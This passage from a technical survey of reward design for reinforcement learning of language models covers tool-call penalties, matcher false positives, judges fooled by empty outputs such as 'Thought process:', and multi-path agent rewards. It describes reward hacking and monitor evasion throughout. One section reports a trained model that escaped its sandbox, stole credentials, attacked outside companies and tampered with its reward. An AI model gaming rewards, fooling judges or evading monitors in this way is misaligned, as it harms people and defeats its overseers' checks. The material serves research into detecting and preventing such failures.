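For a task with four reference calls, the budget is six calls. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so each call beyond the sixth lowers the reward by 0.15 × 0.5 / 6 = 0.0125. Completing one more of the four steps adds 0.125. Considering only these two terms, an extra call raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of completing a missing step.

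Their reward also includes the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference, with a weight of 0.2. This term probably does more than the penalty to discourage random calls. An agent that makes the four correct calls and four calls to unrelated tools loses 0.10 on this term and only 0.025 through the penalty. Repeated calls to a tool from the reference don't lower the share, so only the penalty discourages them.

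To see how much each part mattered, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a four-billion-parameter model with parts of the reward removed. They tested it on multi-turn BFCL tasks, τ²-bench and T-Eval, another tool-use benchmark.

| Reward | BFCL, multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
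| No credit for tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |

On two of the three benchmarks, a penalty without slack did worse than no penalty. This suggests that some of the extra calls were useful and that a strict limit discourages them. But the evidence is weak. Changing only the model that wrote the training data, while keeping the full reward, lowered the BFCL score by 6.4 points, about as much as the largest drop in the table. The researchers also don't report how many calls each version made, so the experiment doesn't show directly that the coverage reward caused extra calls, though the chemistry experiment does show this effect for recall.

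### What each repair leaves open

A precision term stops indiscriminate listing, but the policy can still gain by naming two or three candidates when it is unsure. Giving precision more weight reduces this gain only a little. Under F0.5, a list of two one-word candidates scores 0.56 if one is right, compared with 0.67 under F1. A policy that is sure one of the two is right therefore gains by listing both unless it is more than 56% confident in one of them. Listing two equally likely names still scores slightly more on average than naming one, however small the weight on recall.

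A length cap limits the number of candidates, but the policy can still list as many as fit. Setting the cap at the reference's length would prevent a list of one-word names, but it would also reject longer valid answers such as "Greenwich Palace in London".

One-to-one matching, which ToolRL uses to pair calls, prevents an agent from earning credit twice for the same call. If a task has three reference calls and the agent makes each of them twice, a reward that counts every matching call credits all six, while one-to-one matching credits three. Like the MATCH reward for tool calling, however, it doesn't penalize calls that match nothing, so it also needs a precision term. The chemistry agent's main F1 reward combines one-to-one matching with precision and counts repeated calls as extra calls, so the six calls in this example score 2 × 3 / (6 + 3) = 0.67.

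Another repair is to require a single final answer. The trainer has to check that the answer field contains only one value, because marking the field does not prevent padding. MaskSearch and ZeroSearch both scored only the text marked as the final answer, and the policies padded that text. The check is easy for a number, a date or the letter of a multiple-choice option, because a program can reject anything else. It is harder for names, since "Bonn, Vienna" (two answers) has the same form as "Portland, Oregon" (one answer). Strict exact match enforces a single answer without recognising lists, but it rejects many correct answers that contain a harmless extra word.

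A judge model can distinguish a list from a place name, and a trainer can instruct it to reject answers that don't commit to one candidate. But the policy may then learn to exploit the judge's errors, such as accepting empty phrases. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point to cases where policies learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to detect, or to impersonate the judge.

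Trainers could also keep the original matcher and penalise outputs that a separate monitor flags as lists. But any list the monitor misses would still earn the reward. If the monitor looks for commas, for example, the policy may learn to spread its candidates over several sentences.

Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, which avoids this incentive. When the monitor flags an output, the trainer leaves its reward unchanged but confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, then deletes those parameters after training in the hope of removing the cheating with them. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud et al., 2026), reports tests on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, in settings where a penalty had taught the models to cheat undetected. Deleting the extra parameters reduced or stopped the cheating, including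 kinds that the monitor couldn't detect, while the models kept their improvement on the intended task. The monitors in these experiments were simple, and the method has not yet been tried on lists of candidate answers.

For short factual answers, the best choice is probably a judge told to reject lists, along with regular checks of answer length and human review of a sample of outputs. For tool calls, F1 over the whole list of calls takes little compute and worked well in the chemistry experiment, though it may need to allow some extra calls in tasks where an agent has to explore.

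### Does learning to cheat lead to wider misconduct?

Some researchers worry that a model that learns to game its reward will also behave badly elsewhere. The evidence comes mostly from models that cheated on coding tests. The studies of padding and extra calls described above did not look for wider misconduct.

At Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be hackable (*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*). In simulated security exercises, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. The model they started from never made unauthorised attacks in these simulations. The trained model also tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

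The model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. It seems to have learned to do almost anything for a high score on the current task, without acquiring harmful goals beyond it.

Smaller open models give less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce an earlier Anthropic study with four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models on programming problems where a program could pass by cheating, for instance by quitting with a success code before the tests ran. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the effect on their other behaviour varied greatly between evaluations. One seven-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts in one evaluation, but gave misaligned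 answers to only 5.5% of direct questions about its values.

Part of the effect may also come from how the researchers introduced the cheats. In some runs, they first trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the cheats. For two of the four models, this training increased misaligned behaviour before any reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained only with reinforcement learning cheated without becoming severely misaligned.

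Evidence from real incidents is also unclear. Qi and colleagues tentatively consider reward hacking a plausible contributor to recent attacks by AI models on real computer systems. Anthropic examined four such incidents involving its own models and found that one model had explained away strong evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic found no single cause for this biased reasoning, which also appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on.

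A policy can learn to list many candidates simply because lists scored better than single answers, just as the CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without any concept of a reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on it.

Reinforcement learning can also encourage reward seeking directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader and its users wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

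There is some reason to expect that learning to list candidates leads to less misconduct in other settings than learning to cheat on code. In some of the coding experiments, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them, so the model learned to break an explicit rule. Golechha and colleagues saw more misalignment in runs where the model reasoned openly about the cheat. In the earlier Anthropic study, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misconduct. These results suggest that misconduct spreads more when the model treats the behaviour as forbidden. A policy that answers "Bonn, Vienna" usually breaks no stated rule, although it could if the prompt asks for exactly one answer and the matcher still rewards two.

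## Matching errors and the length of the reference list

A longer reference list covers more valid answers, but it also gives the matcher more chances to make a mistake. Because the reward keeps only the highest score, one false match is enough to reward a wrong answer.

### How errors add up

Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts a bad output with probability e in each comparison, and its errors are independent. It correctly rejects the output in all m comparisons with probability (1 − e)^m, so the probability of a false match is

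1 − (1 − e)^m

Suppose the matcher's errors are independent across references, and it falsely matches an invalid output to any given reference with probability e = 0.02. The chance that the output is rewarded is then 2% with one reference, 10% with five, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. A longer list also makes valid outputs less likely to go unrewarded, because they may agree with more than one reference. If the matcher misses a true match 10% of the time, a valid output that agrees with two references goes unrewarded 1% of the time.

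Graded scores have a similar bias. Suppose each score is the true closeness plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. The largest of ten independent errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so an output that is equally far from ten references scores 1.54 standard deviations too high on average.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which would cancel this bias if it were the same for every output, but bad outputs usually gain more from it. Suppose a judge grades closeness from 0 to 10, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1. Without errors, a good output would score 8 against one of ten references and 3 against the other nine, while a bad output would score 3 against all ten. With errors, the bad output's best score averages 4.54. The good output's best score stays at about 8, because errors almost never lift one of the other nine scores that high. The gap between the two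 best scores shrinks from 5 points to about 3.5.

### When another reference stops helping

Suppose a question has ten valid answers, which make up 50%, 20%, 10%, 6%, 4%, 3%, 2.5%, 2%, 1.5% and 1% of the policy's valid outputs. The builder lists the most common answers first. The matcher always recognises an answer on the list, but each comparison between an output and a different answer has an independent 5% chance of a false match.

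One way to judge the reward is the probability that it accepts a valid output minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. For random errors, as Gupta and Joshi explain, this gap scales the training signal. A valid answer that is missing from the list has the same chance of acceptance as a wrong answer, so only answers on the list contribute to the gap:

gap = coverage × (1 − e)^m

| References | Coverage | Wrong outputs accepted | Gap |
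|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.475 |
| 2 | 70% | 10% | 0.632 |
| 3 | 80% | 14% | 0.686 |
| 4 | 86% | 19% | 0.700 |
| 5 | 90% | 23% | 0.696 |
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 0.599 |

The first four references help and the rest do harm. A new reference widens the gap only if it multiplies coverage by more than 1/(1 − e), which here is a relative increase of 5.3%. The fifth reference raises coverage from 86% to 90%, a relative increase of only 4.7%. With an error rate of 2%, the best list would have eight references.

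However, the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong rises from the first added reference. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the share is 28% with one reference, 46% with four and 62% with ten. In code generation experiments that Gupta and Joshi cover, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same gap, so the best reference list is probably somewhat shorter than this calculation suggests.

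### Shared errors and a policy that finds them

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because every comparison involves the same output and the same matcher. If the errors were identical across comparisons, ten references would accept no more bad outputs than one. Suppose instead that 1% of bad outputs fool the matcher in every comparison, and the rest fool it in about 1% of comparisons, independently. The error rate per comparison is still about 2%, but ten references now accept 10.5% of bad outputs instead of 18%. For normally distributed errors with a correlation of ρ between comparisons, the upward bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 1.54 to 1.09 standard deviations.

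These figures apply to outputs sampled without regard to the matcher's mistakes, but training shifts the policy towards whatever gets rewarded. The 1% of outputs that the matcher wrongly accepts against every reference probably have something in common, which the policy can learn to reproduce. Errors shared across references therefore produce a lower initial false-match rate than independent errors, but are easier for the policy to exploit.

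In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tracked how a checker's error rate changes during training. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a checker that also accepted wrong answers within a fixed relative distance of the right one. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the reward, so learning stalled. Moderate random errors only delayed training.

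The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors, so that the checker accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but training against it produced worse policies, probably because it pushed them towards errors in one direction. A low error rate before training is therefore weak evidence that a matcher is safe to train against. With ten references, a tolerant matcher accepts answers in ten such ranges, and the policy only has to reach the easiest one.

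The experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which the word "python" triggered a reward, also comes from this study. The policy wrote Python-like code and made up the result rather than just adding the word to correct solutions, so rewarding the word also reinforced a bad method. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy mostly put the word before sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. The damage depended on how often the behaviour appeared before training and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers.

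### Rule-based matchers miss answers

A rule-based matcher uses fixed code to compare answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three such matchers for mathematics on the outputs of a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest question set. They also missed more of the correct answers from stronger models, because those models solved harder questions with more complicated answers.

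Matching rules miss more correct answers outside mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example question "Is quantum physics deterministic?" with the reference "No". A typical rule rejects the answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic". Adding that sentence to the reference list would make the rule accept this wording, but not the many others.

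*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on training, using exam questions from 48 subjects. A seven-billion-parameter model reached 24.2% accuracy with a rule-based reward, 27.3% with a judge's yes-or-no verdicts, and 31.2% with the judge's probability of "yes" as a graded reward. The judge was trained on verdicts from a larger model, which also scored the final test, so part of the gain could reflect biases the two models share. The paper's first version (Su and colleagues, 2025) found that only 45.4% of such questions had answers simple enough for rules to check.

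Long reference lists suit rule-based matchers because each extra wording adds coverage and very few false matches, provided the reference itself is correct. A judge already recognises most rewordings, so including them in its list adds little coverage and gives it more chances to err.

### Judges accept outputs with no answer in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judge models ten outputs that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". Each time, the judges also saw the question and the correct reference. The table shows how often the judges accepted these outputs, both on average across the ten outputs and five question sets and for the worst combination of the two.

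| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the results show that a judge can agree well with people on ordinary answers and still fail on outputs that a policy might discover. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had a kappa of 0.88 with human graders (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Yet the same model rated about 90% of the policy's outputs correct when it was the judge in the training run that collapsed into "Thought Process:".

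Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the output. Their explanation is supported by the finding that removing the question from the prompt cut the large Qwen judge's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, and judges often need the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

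Making a judge more accurate can make it easier to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recognise more correct answers. On answers that rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But misleading opening phrases fooled it 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning.

The researchers then trained policies with each judge checking only the answers that the rules rejected. The original judge raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%. With the fine-tuned judge, accuracy peaked at 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned judge's rewards jumped while GPT-4o's ratings of the same policy fell, because the policy had started to produce single symbols such as "{" and long stretches of gibberish.

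The training run that used the original judge showed no such hacking, even though simple tricks often fooled that judge too. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find these tricks. If so, a stronger policy might find them.

### Defences in 2026

One remedy is to train the judge on outputs it wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model solutions to a judge's training data, labelled as wrong answers. The resulting seven-billion-parameter judge accepted their ten trick outputs 0.1% of the time and kept its agreement with people. Zhao and colleagues did not test it as a training reward.

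Li, Wu and Liu (2025) ran that kind of test in *AdvJudge-Zero*. With the original judge, false positives caused collapse in 5 of 10 training runs on one mathematics dataset and 3 of 10 on another, but they caused none with the hardened judge. This protection is incomplete, since Gupta and Joshi report that a new search still found strings that fooled hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning also seem harder to fool. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, one such judge with three billion parameters accepted at most 1.1% of the outputs in each of six main categories of trick. Its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's ratings throughout a training run.

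Occasional use of a trusted checker also helps. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every tenth step prevented most of the stalling. But preventing the "python" collapse took a trusted check every second step, and in most cases the policy still kept producing the trigger.

The evidence for all these defences is still limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models.

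### Keeping a long list safe

Removing duplicate references helps when the matcher is a judge that samples its verdicts, because each copy gives the judge another chance to err. Duplicates have no effect on a matcher that always gives the same verdict for the same input. Near-duplicates cause the same problem for a judge, so the builder of the list can merge "Palace of Placentia" and "Placentia Palace" into one entry. For exact match, both belong on the list, because each covers outputs that the other misses.

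A longer reference list needs a stricter match threshold to keep the overall false-match rate at 2%. With m independent comparisons, each needs a false-match rate of 1 − 0.98^(1/m), which is about 0.2% for ten references. If errors are normally distributed, the threshold has to rise from 2.05 to 2.88 standard deviations above the average score of a wrong output. If a valid output's score against its matching reference averages 4 standard deviations above that of a wrong output, this comparison now misses 13% of valid outputs instead of 3%. When errors are correlated, the threshold doesn't need to be this high. A builder can test a sample of known wrong outputs against the whole list and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable overall rate.

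**A second check on the winning reference.** The trainer can compare the highest-scoring reference with the output again, using a different matcher. If both matchers have a 2% error rate and their errors are independent, this second check lowers the overall false-match rate for ten references from 18% to about 0.4%.

A second judge is unlikely to be that independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39 and error rates of 2%, the second judge would repeat about 40% of the first judge's mistakes, and the overall error rate would fall only to about 7%.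 A rule, such as a comparison of dates or numbers, is therefore a better second check where one exists.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* ran the backup judge only on answers that the rules had rejected, so the judge could recover missed matches but not remove false ones. A second check can catch false matches only if it examines answers that the first check accepted.

People can check for false matches by reading a sample of high-scoring outputs, preferably on hard questions, where false matches make up a larger share of the rewards. If they find no errors in 100 randomly chosen outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence). *Before the Model Learns the Bug* similarly warns that when automated tests find no false positives among the generated cases, there could still be some elsewhere.

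The audits need to continue throughout training, because the policy's outputs change. They need to include reading the outputs, because summary scores can miss problems. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a hacked model whose padding did not show up in its aggregate F1. Counting how often each reference gives the highest score also helps. If one reference suddenly starts to do so much more often, it may be a wrong answer or one that the policy has learned to match by mistake.

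## Tasks of several steps with more than one valid path

An agent's attempt at a task is a sequence of actions, so a reference can be a sequence too. If there are several reference paths, the trainer can either take the best match separately at each step, or score the whole attempt against each path and keep the highest total. Taking the best match at each step can give full marks to an attempt that fails.

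### Best match per step or per path

Suppose an app accepts two ways of paying a bill:

- choose card, enter card number, confirm
- choose transfer, enter account number, confirm

An agent chooses to pay by card, types an account number into the card form and presses confirm, and the payment fails. If the trainer matches each step separately, the choice of card matches the card path, the account number matches the transfer path, and the confirmation matches both. The attempt therefore scores 3 out of 3, though it would score 2 out of 3 if compared with either path as a whole.

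Per-step matching lets each step match a step from any of the valid paths, so the per-step total is never lower than the per-path total. Pooled precision similarly combined words from two names and gave "Mark Clemens" full marks.

Suppose a GRPO group contains a successful card payment, a successful transfer, the mixed attempt, and a card payment that the agent cancels at the last step. Per-step matching gives rewards of 3, 3, 3 and 2, so the mixed attempt has an advantage of +0.58, the same as the two successes. Per-path matching gives 3, 3, 2 and 2, so the mixed attempt's advantage is −1.

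Per-path matching can mark down valid paths when the choices are independent. If a form lets the agent type a date or pick it from a calendar, and type a name or pick it from the contacts, all four combinations work. With two reference paths, per-path matching marks down the other two combinations, while per-step matching accepts all four if the references include both options for each field. With ten such choices, a complete list would need 2^10 = 1,024 paths, but per-step matching needs only 20 reference actions.

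Both rules also fail when an attempt contains an extra step. An agent that closes a pop-up and then pays by card is one step behind the reference throughout, so it scores 0 out of 3.

### Evaluations that accept several paths

Two benchmarks for phone agents accept alternative paths without listing each one in full. *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) marks the essential states of 496 tasks. When the task is to empty a Best Buy shopping cart, for example, the cart page must show the text "Your cart is empty". An attempt passes if it goes through all the essential states in order, whatever it does in between. In 441 of the tasks, the essential states are all on one screen, so the method mostly checks the final state.

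The researchers ran four agents, and people judged 121 of the attempts successful. A rule requiring the same actions as a recorded path identified none of these successes, and a rule allowing extra actions in between identified one. Checking for essential states identified 96, or 79%.

Checking for essential states also lets failures through. The published rates imply that LlamaTouch accepted 171 attempts, 75 of which human judges considered failures. Those 75 were only 4% of all failed attempts, but they made up 44% of the accepted ones because these early agents succeeded only about 6% of the time. Using such a check as the reward for a weak policy would reinforce many failures.

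The choice of essential states can also bring back the bias towards one path. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting YouTube, where an annotator might mark the tap on "Uninstall" as essential although the app may not be installed. They suggest expert review and separate sets of essential states for different paths. *Search-P1* (2026), a method for training search agents, gets its essential steps from several successful attempts instead of one recording. A strong language model attempts each question several times, the method keeps the attempts with correct answers, and language models vote on the smallest set of steps that matter.

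*MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) keeps one recorded path per task but lists every valid action on each of its screens, 2.95 on average. If the agent proposes any of these actions, the benchmark counts the step as correct, shows the next screen of the recorded path, and edits the agent's history as if it had taken the recorded action. In the payment example, an agent that chooses transfer gets credit and then sees the card form. It can't earn credit by mixing the paths, because each list of valid actions applies only to one screen.

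The table compares scoring methods for one agent, based on GPT-4.1. The last column covers the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens.

| Who or what judged success | All tasks | Crowded screens |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.3% | 17.4% |
| Program checks in the live app | 30.6% | 14.6% |
| Several valid actions per screen | 34.0% | 47.9% |
| One recorded path | 16.2% | 29.2% |

Scoring against a single path missed about half of the agent's measured success. It also distorted comparisons between models. In a larger test, GPT-4.1 led GPT-4.1 mini by 10.0 points when scoring accepted several valid actions per screen, but by 4.3 points when it accepted a single path.

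Im and colleagues report that MobiBench agrees with human judges 94.72% of the time, against 50.15% for scoring with a single path. Both figures almost exactly match a comparison of overall success rates (34.0% for MobiBench and 16.2% for a single path, against 32.3% for human judges), so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. On crowded screens, MobiBench's success rate was nearly three times the human judges' rate. The researchers explain that the recorded path is often the shortest, so an agent that picks a harder route is returned to the easy one at the next step. Used as a training reward, the same scheme would give an agent full credit for choosing a route it can't finish.

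With the shortcut, annotators had to visit 991 app pages, compared with an estimated 6,533 to record every valid path.

### References for the state the agent has reached

A trainer can avoid both the mixing problem and the reset to a recorded path by choosing references for the agent's current state. Once the agent has opened the card form, the only correct entry is a card number. If it types an account number, it earns no reward, and the next correct action is to fix the mistake, so pressing confirm earns no reward either.

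| Attempt | Pays the bill? | Per step | Per path | By state reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card, card number, confirm | yes | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Card, account number, confirm | no | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Close pop-up, card, card number, confirm | yes | 0/3 | 0/3 | 4/4 |

It is difficult to supply a reference for any state the agent might reach. *APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for nine browser games, using an expert program written for each game that reads the game's internal state and returns a keyboard or mouse action. The policy, a four-billion-parameter model, receives only screenshots and the state of the keyboard and mouse. At each state it reaches during training, it samples several candidate actions. A candidate scores 1 if it has the same effect on the keyboard and mouse as the expert's action, −0.5 if it is invalid, and 0 otherwise.

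References for states the policy has reached itself can teach it to recover from its own mistakes. In a game about descending a shaft, a policy trained only on the expert's recordings drifted off a conveyor belt and fell onto spikes. The recordings rarely include such a fall. After training on states it had reached itself, the policy steered left in mid-air and landed on a ledge.

A plain count of matches would still give too much weight to easy steps. In the expert's recordings, 93.2% of steps are waiting, so a policy that always waited would match nearly all of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore give more weight to steps where mistakes are costly. A simulation does the opposite of what the expert advises for several steps in a row, then lets the expert take over. If σ is the largest number of wrong steps from which the expert can still recover, the step's weight is

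κ = 1 + β / (1 + σ)

where β sets the strength of the effect. The weight is highest when a single wrong step is fatal (σ = 0).

This stage of training raised the success rate from 43.3% to 57.8%, but it combined the reward with direct imitation of the expert's actions. The rate fell below the starting point with the reward alone (39.4%), with imitation alone (28.1%), and with both but no weighting (40.6%). The two smaller drops could be chance, since the test had 360 episodes, but the experiment gives no evidence that the matching reward works by itself.

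The expert programs took considerable effort to write, as the researchers inspected failed games and revised each program until it succeeded at least half the time on every task. Like final-state checks, the programs also need access to the internal state. Text games are an easier case. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) uses five that provide a reference action in every state. In other settings, a teacher model can propose the references, as in ActionOPD, or a judge can replace them, as in PRO-CUA.

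An expert program that returns one action per state also leaves out valid alternatives. On the payment screen, it would pick either card or transfer, and the policy would lose reward for choosing the other. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that imitating such an expert may reduce the variety of the policy's behaviour. If the program returned every acceptable action, the trainer could score the policy's choice against each one and use the highest score as the reward.

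### Partial credit for admissible actions

*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) saves resources by using only states from recorded expert attempts. The model receives the expert's action and an alternative sampled from the untrained model, in random order, and must pick the better one. The reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0.1 for any other admissible action, with 0.5 subtracted if the answer lacks the required tags.

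An admissible action is one that the environment allows at that point, whether or not it helps. On the payment screen, "choose transfer" would earn 0.1, and so would "cancel". The credit can teach the model to name possible actions, but it doesn't show whether an action belongs to a second valid path. The researchers switched it off for WebShop, a simulated online shop, because search queries there are open-ended and no list can contain them all.

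Each reference fits its state because both come from the same expert attempt. However, if the expert paid by card and the sampled alternative was to pay by transfer, the model learns to reject a valid choice. Liu and colleagues remove only alternatives identical to the expert's action and assume the rest are usually worse.

That assumption seems to have held well enough on the benchmarks tested. Adding this stage before ordinary imitation learning raised an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 85.7% to 89.8%, and its score on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, from 21.9 to 32.9. Doubling the imitation training instead gave 84.8% and 22.0, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. On WebShop, the advantage over longer imitation training was only 0.6 points. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the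 0.1 credit.

### Collecting the same reward twice

Even with a correct reference for every state, an agent can earn reward by repeating the same actions. In the payment app, it can choose card, go back, and choose card again. After ten actions it has matched the reference five times, while paying the bill earns only three matches. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned a similar loop.

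Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, designed a reward called SCPO that blocks such loops. It gives partial credit to failed attempts, using a successful attempt from the same group as the reference. A small language model scores the similarity of each failed step to each step of the success, from 0 to 1. A failed step earns credit only if it meets two conditions:

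- Its similarity to a reference step is at least 0.6.
- That reference step lies beyond every reference step that has already paid out.

The credit is (similarity − 0.4) / 0.6, and the trainer halves it on ALFWorld. Each reference step can be credited at most once, so the length of the successful attempt limits the total, however long the failed attempt is.

To test the second condition, Xu and colleagues removed it and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld three times. Average success fell from 93.7% to 90.1%. With so few runs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the overall drop could be due to chance. The effect varied a lot by kind of task. Success fell from 88.6% to 66.5% on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp and from 90.9% to 77.8% on tasks with two objects to move, but it rose slightly on three of the other four kinds.

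Another safeguard in SCPO probably limited the damage. The credit affects only the comparison of individual steps, while a separate advantage for the whole attempt still depends on whether it succeeded. A reward based only on step matches would lack this protection against loops.

"Forward" in SCPO refers to positions in the reference, not to time. The trainer goes through the failed steps in an order based on their length, so a late action can be matched to an early reference step. This did better than chronological order (93.7% against 90.4%), perhaps because the opening steps of most attempts look alike and would use up the credit. But the reward therefore doesn't depend on whether the agent acted in a workable order. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a matched step may be irrelevant or harmful in context.

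SCPO uses the longest success in the group as the reference, which gave 93.7% against 91.7% for the shortest. But a long success may include detours. *Back to the Definition* (2026) cites a finding from GraphGPO, an earlier method, that 65% of steps in successful attempts did not meaningfully advance the task, while 22% of steps in failed attempts did. SCPO also needs at least one success in the group. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability 0.95⁸ = 66%, and SCPO then adds nothing.

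Another approach measures how far each state is from success. *RewardFlow* (2026) joins the attempts in a group into one graph wherever they pass through the same state, then finds the shortest observed route from each state to a success. If the reward for an action is the reduction in this distance, choosing card earns +1 and going back earns −1, so the loop earns nothing. Each payment route counts once an attempt has completed it.

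### Matching the nearest expert state

Researchers in imitation learning encountered the same problem with simulated robots. A simple imitation reward increases as the robot's state and action get closer to the nearest example in an expert's demonstration. This is a max-over-references reward in which every moment of the demonstration is a reference. Suppose the expert moves through positions 1, 2 and 3, and the robot stays at position 1 for three steps. Its distance to the nearest expert position is always 0, so it earns the maximum reward without moving.

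*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) prevents this by using up each expert example once the robot has matched it. The robot that stays at position 1 now has distances of 0, 1 and 2. The idea comes from optimal transport, the problem of moving piles of earth into holes with the least total work. The robot's steps are the piles and the expert's examples are the holes, each of which can hold only a fixed amount. The least total work is called the Wasserstein distance.

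Finding the assignment with the smallest total distance requires the whole attempt, but the robot needs a reward at each step. Dadashi and colleagues therefore match each step to the nearest expert position not yet used up. The resulting total can be larger than necessary. With expert positions 0 and 3, a robot that visits 2 and then 4 uses up position 3 first and has to match 4 with 0, for a total distance of 1 + 4 = 5. The best assignment gives 2 + 1 = 3. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes another drawback, which is that the reward for a state depends on what the robot did earlier.

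When Dadashi and colleagues let the robot match the same example without limit, performance dropped significantly on three of their six simulated tasks. They call the limit indispensable for recovering the expert's behaviour, but three tasks out of six don't support so strong a claim. Still, their results are averages over ten training runs, which makes them better evidence against repeated matching than the SCPO comparison is.

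Limited capacity causes a new problem if the demonstrations follow different paths. Suppose the expert demonstrates one card payment and one transfer, each with three steps. The agent takes only three steps, so each must be matched to two of the six expert steps. A perfect card payment matches the card steps exactly, but it must also be matched to the transfer steps. If the distance compares only actions, a failed attempt that mixes the two methods gets the same total distance as the successful card payment. Scoring the attempt against each demonstration separately and keeping the best result removes this tie, because the card payment then has a distance of zero and the mixed attempt still has one wrong step.

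## Why training favours one valid answer over the others

A max-over-references reward can give full marks to several answers or paths, but trained policies usually settle on one of them. If the reward treats the answers equally, this preference must come from how training raises the reward. A graded matcher can also contribute by scoring one valid answer slightly higher than another.

### A reward with no preference

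With exact match, the expected reward on a question is Z, the total probability the policy assigns to accepted answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any policy that gives only accepted answers is optimal, however it divides its probability among them.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose each possible output i has its own adjustable score z_i, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k). The expected reward is J = Σ p_k r_k, and its slope with respect to one score is

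∂J/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − J)

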